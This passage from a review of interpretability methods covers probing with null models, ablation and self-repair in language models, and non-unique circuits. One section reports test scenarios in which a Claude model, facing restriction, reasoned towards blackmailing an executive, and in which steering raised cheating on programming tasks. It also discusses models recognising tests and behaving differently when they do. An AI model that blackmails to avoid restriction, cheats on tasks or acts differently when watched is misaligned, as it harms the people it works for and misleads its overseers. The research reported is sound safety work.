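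| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | One direction for the topic and another for the act predict the test data equally well |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | The probe can read deception, so the researcher says the network uses it |

Larger samples and standard statistics can deal with estimation error but not non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deepest of the four problems. A comparison with random networks mainly addresses the last one, because it shows how much of a probe's success depends on what the network learned.

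To make this comparison, researchers train the same kind of probe on the real network and on B networks that lack the mechanism in question. If k of the B networks do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to pass the usual 0.05 threshold.

The researchers applied this test with 100 randomised versions of BERT. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews were much more accurate than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised models at any layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but the accuracy of these probes is not good evidence that it did. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in the middle layers.

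The choice of null model determines what the test can show. In a third experiment, the researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activity on their names. They randomised the model's layers but kept its learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers explained slightly more than the embeddings and clearly more than the random layers by the end. The model had therefore learned some geography, but much of what the probes found in its later layers was already in the embeddings, which a comparison with a fully randomised model would not have revealed.

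Beating a random network is still a weak test. A feature that responds to deception as a topic could easily pass it, since recognising a topic across many different texts takes some learning. The result would show that training had produced something related to deception, but not that the feature tracked the act of deceiving.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed attempt by Anthropic to read the internal state of one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and test the reading. The researchers looked for directions in the model's activity that represent emotions, starting from a list of 171 emotion words. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. They averaged the model's activity over the stories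 for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions along which activity varied a lot in neutral text. They called the results emotion vectors.

There is good evidence that these vectors are active when the concept is present. They responded to situations that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a user's dog dying. They also responded when the meaning changed but the wording barely did, such as when a user reported taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller instead of a safe one.

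There is less evidence for the reverse, that the emotion is present whenever the vector is active. Sofroniew and colleagues checked the texts that activated each vector most and found that they illustrated the right emotion. They also read the 50 top-ranked transcripts for each vector from more than 6,000 evaluations of the model. Like any label based on top texts, these checks don't show what weaker activity means or how often the vector is active for some other reason. The researchers say the vectors probably still reflect some accidental properties of the stories.

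Even if the emotion is present, it may not belong to Claude. The vectors respond to the emotions of the user, fictional characters and the assistant. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be restricted and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Activity in the "desperate" vector rose sharply when the model read the executive's plea to keep the affair private. It was also high later, when the model reasoned towards blackmail. As with deception, activity in this vector alone can't show whether the model is reading about desperation or acting on it.

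The steering tests show that the vectors affect the model's behaviour. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model for the blackmail test, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. They added or subtracted vectors at 5% of the typical size of the activity.

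| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects, and adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Both findings count against the idea that any disturbance of this size would make the model behave badly. In a second test, which produced similar results, the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. As they moved from strongly subtracting "desperate" to strongly adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%.

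Another experiment tested whether the vectors that predict the model's preferences also influence them. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (r = 0.71). Adding that vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points, which on the usual Elo scale would turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Across 35 vectors, those that best predicted the model's preferences also changed them most when added (r = 0.85). However, the researchers added the vectors at half the typical size of the model's internal activity, which may be far more than ever occurs naturally.

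These results show that the vectors affect the model's choices, but not how the "desperate" vector does this. It might make the situation seem more urgent, make the model give less weight to rules, or make frantic text more likely, which then leads to frantic decisions. The last can't be the whole explanation, because the steered model cheated on one programming task with no visible emotion in its reasoning. The results also don't show that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion.

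One proposal is to monitor such vectors while a model is in use and run extra checks when their activity is extreme. Steering results can't show how well this would work, because a vector that strongly affects blackmail could also be active in thousands of harmless conversations about eviction or illness.

Anthropic now relies more heavily on internal evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs may reveal less. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the company's newer tools, a pair of models trained together. The first model describes a pattern of activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct it from the description. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6,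 the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in a description is true, so the researchers corroborated their findings with other methods.

Suspicion of being tested has become an important case because a model that behaves well only during tests would make the tests misleading. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus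 5.5.

The true share depends on error rates that these scores don't provide. Suppose the procedure gives a high score to 90% of transcripts in which awareness affected a choice. The true share is about 45% if the procedure also gives a high score to 5% of the other transcripts, but about 22% if it does so for 30% of them.

The post's main objection is that Anthropic says little about whether test awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Steering could help answer that. Researchers could suppress the internal signs of test awareness, rerun the same scenarios and compare the model's choices. They would also need to check that suppressing other directions of similar size didn't change its behaviour just as much.

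## What removing parts of a neural network shows

Researchers can switch off any part of an artificial network for one run and switch it back on for the next. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models (2026)* describes a common way to do this. The researcher multiplies a part's output by a gate, which is normally 1, and sets it to 0 to ablate the part. The learned weights don't change, so the intact network remains available for comparison.

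Ablating a part of a neural network replaces its output with another number, such as zero. Later parts still receive that number as input, so the result depends on which number the researcher chooses.

### Choosing a replacement value

To remove a part of a neural network, researchers usually replace its activity with zero, its average activity, or its activity on another input. They may pick that input at random or choose one that differs from the original in one respect, such as having the opposite answer.

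Suppose a network's output is P + Q − 5. P is 5 on every input, while Q is +1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The two answers are equally common. The table shows how far each replacement moves the output on average.

| Replacement | Part P | Part Q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 1 |
| Average activity | 0 | 1 |
| Activity on a random input | 0 | 1 |
| Activity on an input with the opposite answer | 0 | 2 |

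Zero ablation makes P look five times as important as Q, and the other methods make P look irrelevant. All of these results are correct, because each method tests something different. Zero ablation tests whether the network depends on the part's output, including any constant level that later parts rely on, as a radio relies on a steady supply voltage. Mean ablation tests whether the output's variation from one input to the next matters. Substituting the activity from another input tests whether it matters which input the activity came from.

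*Thinking Sparks! (2025)* describes a part's activity as its average plus its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The researchers used zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation they tried barely distinguished between groups of heads. They treat a large effect as evidence only that the network needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

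Each method can also put the network into an unnatural state. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a part. The average may be no better, because a unit whose activity is always either 0 or 10 might average 5, a value that later parts have never received. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits (2025)* acknowledges this objection but uses mean ablation anyway, partly because a stricter test was much harder for its circuits to pass.

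Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that the part carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put later parts into states that never occurred in training. To find out how much a part contributes, researchers usually want to measure deletion alone.

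Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, replaces the part's activity with whichever constant does the least harm. Every constant deletes all the information about the current input, so if zero does more harm than the best constant, the difference must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model. For a typical part, the best constant did only 11% as much harm as zero and 33% as much as the part's average activity. Most of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from the replacement value, not from losing the part's information.

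The methods also ranked the parts differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one they got by using activity from a similar sentence with different names. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

The choice of ablation method doesn't always change the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization (2025)* studied a model that had picked up from examples that it should add 1 to the answer of every sum. The researchers used three methods, including zero and mean ablation, to remove the attention heads they thought were responsible. Each time, the model gave the ordinary answer to every sum. *Beyond Importance (2026)* found that three methods identified the same group of parts as most important for recalling facts in GPT-2 small, but gave different estimates of how much it mattered.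 If a part looks important under only one method, the result may reflect the values used to replace the part's activity more than the part's role.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Even a well-chosen replacement can give the wrong impression if other parts compensate. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to finish sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads, which they called name movers, do much of the copying of that name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, others, which they called backup name movers, began copying the name.

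A language model gives each possible next word a raw score called a logit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the margin between two names, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Ablating all three name movers reduced the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. A margin of 2.57 makes "Mary" about 13 times as probable as "John", and 2.29 makes it about ten times as probable. The same ablation roughly tripled the direct contribution of eight backup heads, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate ablations combined.

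In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues found that whole layers could compensate in a similar way in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

In a more systematic study in 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause. Some of the self-repair came from normalisation, in which the network divides its activity by the activity's overall size. If a part contributes 4 and the overall size is 10, its contribution after normalisation is 0.4. If ablating another part reduces the overall size to 8, that contribution rises to 0.5, although the first part hasn't changed. Some also came from a few neurons that normally counteract the output of an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed.

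### How self-repair distorts the results

Because of self-repair, ablating a main part does less damage than its contribution suggests. Ablating a backup while the main part still works may do no damage, as in the parallel design described earlier.

The error can be large enough to reverse a part's apparent role. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the same kind of sentence in six models from the Pythia family, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated heads that supported the right name and accounted for the result with an equation:

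fall in margin = contribution removed − reduced suppression − backup response − change from normalisation

Reduced suppression comes from heads that normally lower the score of the word the model is about to predict. When "Mary" has less support, these heads lower its score less. The backup response is the total change in the contributions of all the other parts.

The researchers then blocked most of the compensation by holding the suppressing heads and selected backup heads at their normal outputs.

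| Model size | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with compensation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the two smaller models, the margin rose slightly after the researchers ablated heads that supported the right answer. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that those heads had lowered the margin. In the largest model, ablation reduced the margin, but by about a third less than the heads' direct contribution.

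In these results, the amount of self-repair also differs too much between models for a simple correction to work. Gupta and colleagues found that larger models generally compensated less. They saw a similar trend in another family of models, but only on this one task.

### Ablation as a dose

Most studies of self-repair compare a network before and after an ablation. These two measurements can't show whether another part switched on when the main part failed or had been responding in proportion to the main part's signal all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this by gradually changing a part's signal.

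Researchers asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons, which they called the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

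They then set the core's activity to different values. If m is the midpoint between its activities on the two statements, and Δ is its activity on the partner minus its activity on the current statement, then setting it to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the signal unchanged. At 0, the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the partner's activity.

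Suppose a core neuron has activity 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Suppose also that its average over the whole collection is 5.

| New activity | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |
| 5 (mean ablation) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Here zero ablation doubles the false statement's signal and inverts the true statement's, leaving it stronger than normal, rather than removing either signal. Mean ablation only halves the true statement's signal and partly inverts the false statement's. If the researcher substitutes activity from a random statement, the size of the change depends on which statement is drawn.

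Ahmad and colleagues found that these differences matter in real models. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if true and false statements are equally common, but it can be far from neutral for a particular pair. The dose is calculated by dividing by the difference between the two activities, so a pair with a small difference receives a large dose. In their data, mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes up to 5.1.

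### One neuron's line

Next, the researchers measured how much later parts contributed to the verdict at each dose. They replaced a later part's activity with its activity on the partner statement, under a matching dose, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution means the part supported the right verdict, and a negative one means it opposed it. They call the units and directions they tested "directions", and summarise the results with a straight line:

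contribution = constant + slope × dose

A part is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if its slope is positive, meaning its contribution falls with the signal.

One neuron in the last layer of the Qwen model is a strong counterweight. On true statements, its line has a constant of −1.779 and a slope of −1.162. The table compares this line with the researchers' measurements.

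| Dose | Contribution from the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.94 | −2.86 |
| −1 | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| −3 | +1.71 | +2.93 |
| −7 | +6.36 | +4.08 |

At a dose of 0, the line gives −1.78. Removing the core's signal therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 1.16, which offsets some of the damage. The neuron still opposes the right verdict, but less than before. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated networks might think it had started to help. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent self-repair happens this way, when a part that was already opposing a signal opposes it less because the signal has weakened.

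The line predicts the neuron's contribution well between −1 and +1. The researchers fitted it using doses of −1, 0 and +1, then tested it at −0.5 and +0.5. For this neuron, the largest error was 2.4% of its range. Outside those limits, the line predicts too small a contribution at −3 and too large a contribution at −7.

Across the four models, 68 of the 81 directions that the core could influence had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

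The researchers also looked for this pattern in the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. They varied the signal from two of the name movers and examined ten later heads. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights, including five of the heads that Wang and colleagues had called backups. A head already known for suppressing the word that the model is about to predict had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89.

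One part can mask another's response. As the dose changed, the contribution of one of the remaining heads first fell and then rose. This head received much of the name movers' signal through the suppressing head, which was also changing. When the researchers included the suppressing head in the core, the first head's response became almost linear and nearly four times as steep.

### How much the dose study explains

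The 68 out of 81 directions are those whose contribution changed with the dose, whether or not it followed a straight line. Straight lines did predict the held-out doses fairly well, accounting for between 65% and 91% of the variance in each model. But those doses lay between the ones used to fit the lines, so any smooth curve would have done reasonably well. Joining the nearest measured points gave a much better fit, and so did a curve with a squared term. The response is therefore smooth and roughly, but not exactly, straight.

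"Opposition" is also a misleading description of some counterweights. One neuron in the Mistral model has a constant of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. In the intact model it contributes 0.095 − 0.093 = 0.002, or almost nothing. Without the core's signal, it contributes 0.095 in favour of the right verdict, as a dormant backup would, so it seems fair to call it a backup. Ahmad and colleagues can also describe the neuron as supporting the verdict by one route while the core's signal cancels that support, and the straight line suggests a gradual response rather than a sudden switch.

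Gupta and colleagues ablated ten important heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and found 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression by the known suppressing heads contributed 0.32 of this, and the other parts contributed 0.51. When the researchers ablated at least 20 heads, the other parts always contributed at least twice as much as the suppressing heads. The best-known suppressing heads therefore account for only part of the repair. This doesn't refute the dose study, because some of the other parts could be counterweights too.

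Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task, in which the model gave a one-word verdict. They chose parts whose weights were clearly linked to words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere. They also acknowledge that their results do not rule out parts that are unconnected to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

The network's weights partly predicted which parts would respond. Later parts whose input weights more closely matched the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. But the match couldn't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also predicted a part's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, so it isn't specific to compensation.

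### Finding backups after the main parts are gone

Ablating parts of an intact network one at a time can't identify backups, because removing a perfectly dormant backup has no effect, and neither does removing an irrelevant part. Gong and colleagues proved that the two can also have the same activity and the same local influence on the output, so no score based only on these measurements can distinguish them.

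Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each part's effect twice, once while the main parts are present and once after the researcher has removed them. The score is the difference. A simplified example shows why both measurements matter:

| Part | Effect with main parts present | Effect with main parts removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Part with a separate role | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
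| Irrelevant part | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backup is indistinguishable from the irrelevant part in the first measurement and ranks below the part with a separate role in the second, so only the growth between the two measurements identifies it. The method also avoids testing every combination of parts. Once the researcher has chosen three main heads in GPT-2 small, the method needs only two ablations for each of the other 141.

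Gong and colleagues tested whether conditional co-ablation could find the eight known backup name movers. They measured success as the probability that a randomly chosen backup would rank above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.94. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67, and a version that measured effects only after the removal scored 0.76.

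To check whether any serious damage would have exposed the same heads, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. Removing the 16 closest sets gave an average score of 0.40, worse than guessing. The backups therefore responded specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any damage of that size.

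The researchers also confirmed that the heads they found carried out the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. This reduced the margin by a further 0.90. Doing the same to eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, though the results varied a lot.

The evidence from other circuits is weaker. A part's growth score agreed with its measured contribution to repair in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads chosen by the method helped to complete a circuit more than random heads did. They did better than the next most important heads of the same type, a stronger comparison, in only five of the eight.

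The method is also designed to find parts whose effects grow, so it can miss counterweights. The Qwen neuron's opposition shrinks from 2.94 to 1.78 when the core loses its signal, so its effect gets smaller even though the change helps preserve the right verdict. The researcher also has to know the main parts in advance, and for most behaviours, finding them is a large part of the problem.

### Loss of content and mere disturbance

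Ablation can also exaggerate the importance of what a part computes. Any replacement for the part's output changes the input to later parts, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any change of that size.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in MambaVision, a family of image-classifying networks that combine attention with Mamba, another method of passing information between parts of an image. They ablated one block of units at a time by replacing its output with its average. They then made a change of the same size in the same place, but shuffled which unit received which part of it.

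Suppose mean ablation changes four units by 3, −1, 0 and 2. A shuffled version might change them by 0, 3, 2 and −1. The squared changes sum to 14 in both cases, so the disturbances are equally large, but the shuffled one is unrelated to what the block computed. If mean ablation does more damage than the shuffled version, that is evidence that the block's content matters.

In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a single block reduced accuracy on 50,000 images by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled changes reduced accuracy by only 0.016 points more on average, and only one of the 12 blocks showed a reliable effect of content. The blocks' positions mattered more. Two disturbances of about the same size reduced accuracy by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another.

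The test can detect when content matters. Real ablation was worse than the shuffled version by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small, a network that uses only attention, and by up to 1.0 point in Swin-T, another attention network.

These comparisons favour MambaVision to some extent, since a block whose removal lowers performance by only 0.1 points can't have a large content effect. When Kousar and Zia measured content effects relative to the total damage, the smallest MambaVision model (0.20) was similar to Swin-T (0.24), while DeiT-Small was higher (0.91).

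MambaVision's blocks do compute something useful. The results were very different when the researchers ablated all the blocks of one type together. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Blocks | Sum of separate ablations | Ablated together | Shuffled changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Six attention blocks | 3.0 | 20.6 | 7.8 |

For the shuffled changes in this table, the researchers applied the same shuffle to neighbouring blocks, so that changes that reinforced one another in the real ablation would still do so. The real ablation was far more damaging than the shuffled changes. The network needs the content that the blocks carry together, but it usually still works when only one block is removed.

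In each stage of MambaVision, all the Mamba blocks come before all the attention blocks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a block's type from the effect of its position. The attention blocks look much more important than the Mamba blocks, but this may be because of their position.

A shuffled change isn't always a fair comparison either. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change reduced accuracy by 10.1 points and the real ablation by 1.4, perhaps because shuffling put large changes into units that normally change little. Kousar and Zia therefore also reversed the sign of about half the changes, which keeps each unit's change the same size. In MambaVision, this gave nearly the same results as shuffling.

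They also replaced each block's output with its output on a random image, so that the replacement was something the block really produces. This ranked the blocks in almost the same order as mean ablation, but did more damage. Two random outputs typically differ by about √2 times as much as one output differs from the average, so the larger disturbance probably caused at least some of the extra damage.

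### Networks and damaged brains

Removing exactly one part of a network at a time solves the problem of correlated damage. In the stroke example, every patient who lost area A had also lost area B, so B looked responsible for the deficit. In a network, a researcher can remove B alone, see no deficit, and then remove A. The researcher also knows exactly which parts are missing and can repeat the experiment on the same inputs.

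Ablation doesn't solve the problem of dependence between parts. The suppressing heads in GPT-2 change their output when the name movers are removed, just as an intact brain region can change its activity in diaschisis. Ablation is most like suddenly silencing a brain region, because a network with fixed weights can't recover over the following days as the songbirds that lost Nif did. All its self-repair takes place within a single run.

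Reversible removal allows experiments that would be impossible with patients. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models (2026)* describes 54 "lesions" in language models, most of which consisted of many attention heads. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal made a target output more likely than not. In the 50 lesions with at least two heads, removing any single head never had this effect. Nearly every head in the final sets was necessary, but this was largely because the search had discarded unnecessary heads.

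The researchers then restored the normal outputs of some heads while the model read the prompt, but kept those heads switched off while it wrote its answer. The intact models typically answered 8.5 of 15 questions correctly, and the lesioned ones answered 4. Restoring all the heads raised the score to 8, while restoring the single most helpful head raised it to 5.5. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the heads' outputs on the prompt, and no single head accounted for most of it. Restoring heads one at a time can't show which head feeds which, so researchers would have to restore the connections between them separately to find out.

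## Different mechanisms that pass the same tests

Full access to an artificial network is most likely to single out one explanation when the network is very small, because researchers can then check every candidate, as Méloux and colleagues did.

### Two ways to look for a mechanism

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then work out what its units compute. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm, then search the network for units that hold its intermediate values.

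Researchers judge a circuit by its circuit error. They run the circuit on its own, without the rest of the network, and compare its outputs with the full network's:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which the two outputs agree) / (all inputs tested)

An error of 0 means the circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly. The researchers then assign an operation, such as "and" or "or", to each unit. This interpretation is consistent if each unit's activity always matches the result its operation should give.

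Researchers judge a proposed algorithm by its interchange intervention accuracy, which is based on activation patching. They run the network on one input, the base, but give the units that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables the activity they had on another input, the source. They then make the same swap in the algorithm. The accuracy is the proportion of base and source pairs for which the algorithm's output matches the network's.

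The test can expose a wrong explanation. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network computes exclusive-or by subtracting "A and B" from "A or B". In the difference network described earlier, swapping the "A and B" unit gives the predicted output for all 16 pairs of inputs. The sum network has no such unit, and a researcher who mistook its "A and not B" unit for one would predict the output correctly for only eight pairs.

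### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. They found 85 circuits with zero error. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

They also tested two candidate algorithms and looked for every way to map the algorithms' variables onto the network's units. They found 159 minimal mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. "Minimal" roughly means that no mapping was part of a larger one that also worked.

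The results were similar when the researchers trained many more networks on simple logical rules. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of mappings from 8 to 3,700. The counts of circuit interpretations are underestimates, because the researchers had to leave out circuits that used most of the network.

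Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had fewer units to spare for each rule. The drop was significant from one rule to four, but not from four to six.

Poor training doesn't seem to explain the results. Training the networks to a much lower error only modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

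### Rivals that hardly differ

One objection is that many of these explanations are trivial variants of each other. The paper's appendix partly supports this with a list of all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another exclusive-or network, some of which differ only in situations that never arise.

For example, suppose a "not both" unit is active unless both inputs are on, and a "neither" unit is active only when both are off. The "neither" unit is then never active without the "not both" unit. If a later unit is active exactly when the "not both" unit is, it might be copying that unit, or it might be computing whether at least one of the two units is active. These operations would differ only if the "neither" unit were active alone, which can't happen in normal use. If we treat interpretations as the same when they give every unit the same value on every input, the 24 interpretations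 reduce to six.

Those six do disagree about what individual units compute. In this circuit, the activity of both units in the first hidden layer falls as more inputs come on. Suppose such a unit has these activities:

| Inputs that are on | Activity | Label if "active" means above 0.5 | Label if "active" means above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

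The unit computes "not both" with the lower threshold and "neither" with the higher one. The circuit needs one unit of each kind, but either unit can play either role. It might be better to describe both units as counting how many inputs are on, but Méloux and colleagues allowed only operations with yes-or-no answers, so some of the ambiguity comes from that restriction.

Similarly, in the search that began with algorithms, four of 56 formulas for exclusive-or fitted the same network perfectly. All four amount to "A or B, but not both". Two of them are the same formula with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, and the other two add a redundant step. Even if we ignore these trivial differences, the signal for "A or B" could be in either of two units.

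The raw counts therefore exaggerate the problem, perhaps by a lot. But discarding trivial variants doesn't leave a single explanation in this example.

### Evidence from larger models

Another objection is that such tiny networks are unlike real models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger networks, but argue that someone would have to show why.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs, layers of 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 units, and a single output. They couldn't check every circuit in the whole network, so they searched only the part from the first three-unit layer onwards and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Each can be combined with the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 working circuits. But the part they searched was no bigger than their toy networks, so this is weak evidence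 about large networks.

Studies of language models published in 2026 provide better evidence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that several circuits with almost no parts in common could each perform the same task faithfully. It argues that this happens in normal operation, not only as self-repair after an ablation. That is hard to establish because the usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it, and a circuit that works alone might contribute little when the whole model is running.

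*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) is closest to the original study. It took groups of neurons that researchers might report as the mechanism for answering a question, and tested every subset of each group in pretrained models from three families. Alternative mechanisms were common when the model had low confidence in its answer, and less common when its confidence was high. This suggests that the problem occurs in language models but varies by behaviour.

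It is less clear whether the competing circuits in language models work in different ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits were still not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but its title suggests that they share a mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when looking for a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

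The circuit a researcher finds may also depend on the size of the parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits in five language models and found that those made of large components were consistent within a task but consisted mostly of the same blocks across tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but they also varied within a task. Using larger parts can therefore make a circuit look more stable while revealing less about the particular task.

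### Mappings that do the work themselves

The what-then-where strategy has a further problem, which is that its results depend on how complicated the mapping between the network and the algorithm can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on complexity, researchers can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, under a few other assumptions:

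- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

To see why, suppose a layer gives each of the four exclusive-or inputs its own code, and later layers simply look up the answer.

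| A | B | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

One researcher thinks the layer stores A and B as separate variables. To change A from 0 to 1 when the code is 2, the mapping decodes 2 as "A = 0, B = 1", changes A and encodes the result as 4. The network returns 0, as the researcher predicted. Another researcher thinks the layer stores only whether A and B are equal. To change "different" to "equal", the mapping replaces code 2 with code 1, and the network again returns 0. Both explanations pass because the mapping carries out the steps the researchers attribute to the network.

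The proof does not cover layers that discard information, such as the hidden layer of the sum network. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct.

They found such mappings in experiments, using sentences like the one about Mary and John and an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. This is the causal counterpart of the random-network results in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

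The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Not every algorithm fit in practice, either. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with the flexible mapping, although the researchers thought a more powerful mapping would have succeeded.

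Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, which can rotate the activation space but not bend it. This assumes that the network represents each variable along straight directions, which is plausible for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model with a variable that is both causally relevant and represented non-linearly. But it cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using clearly non-linear representations. A linear search might miss the mechanism in such a network.

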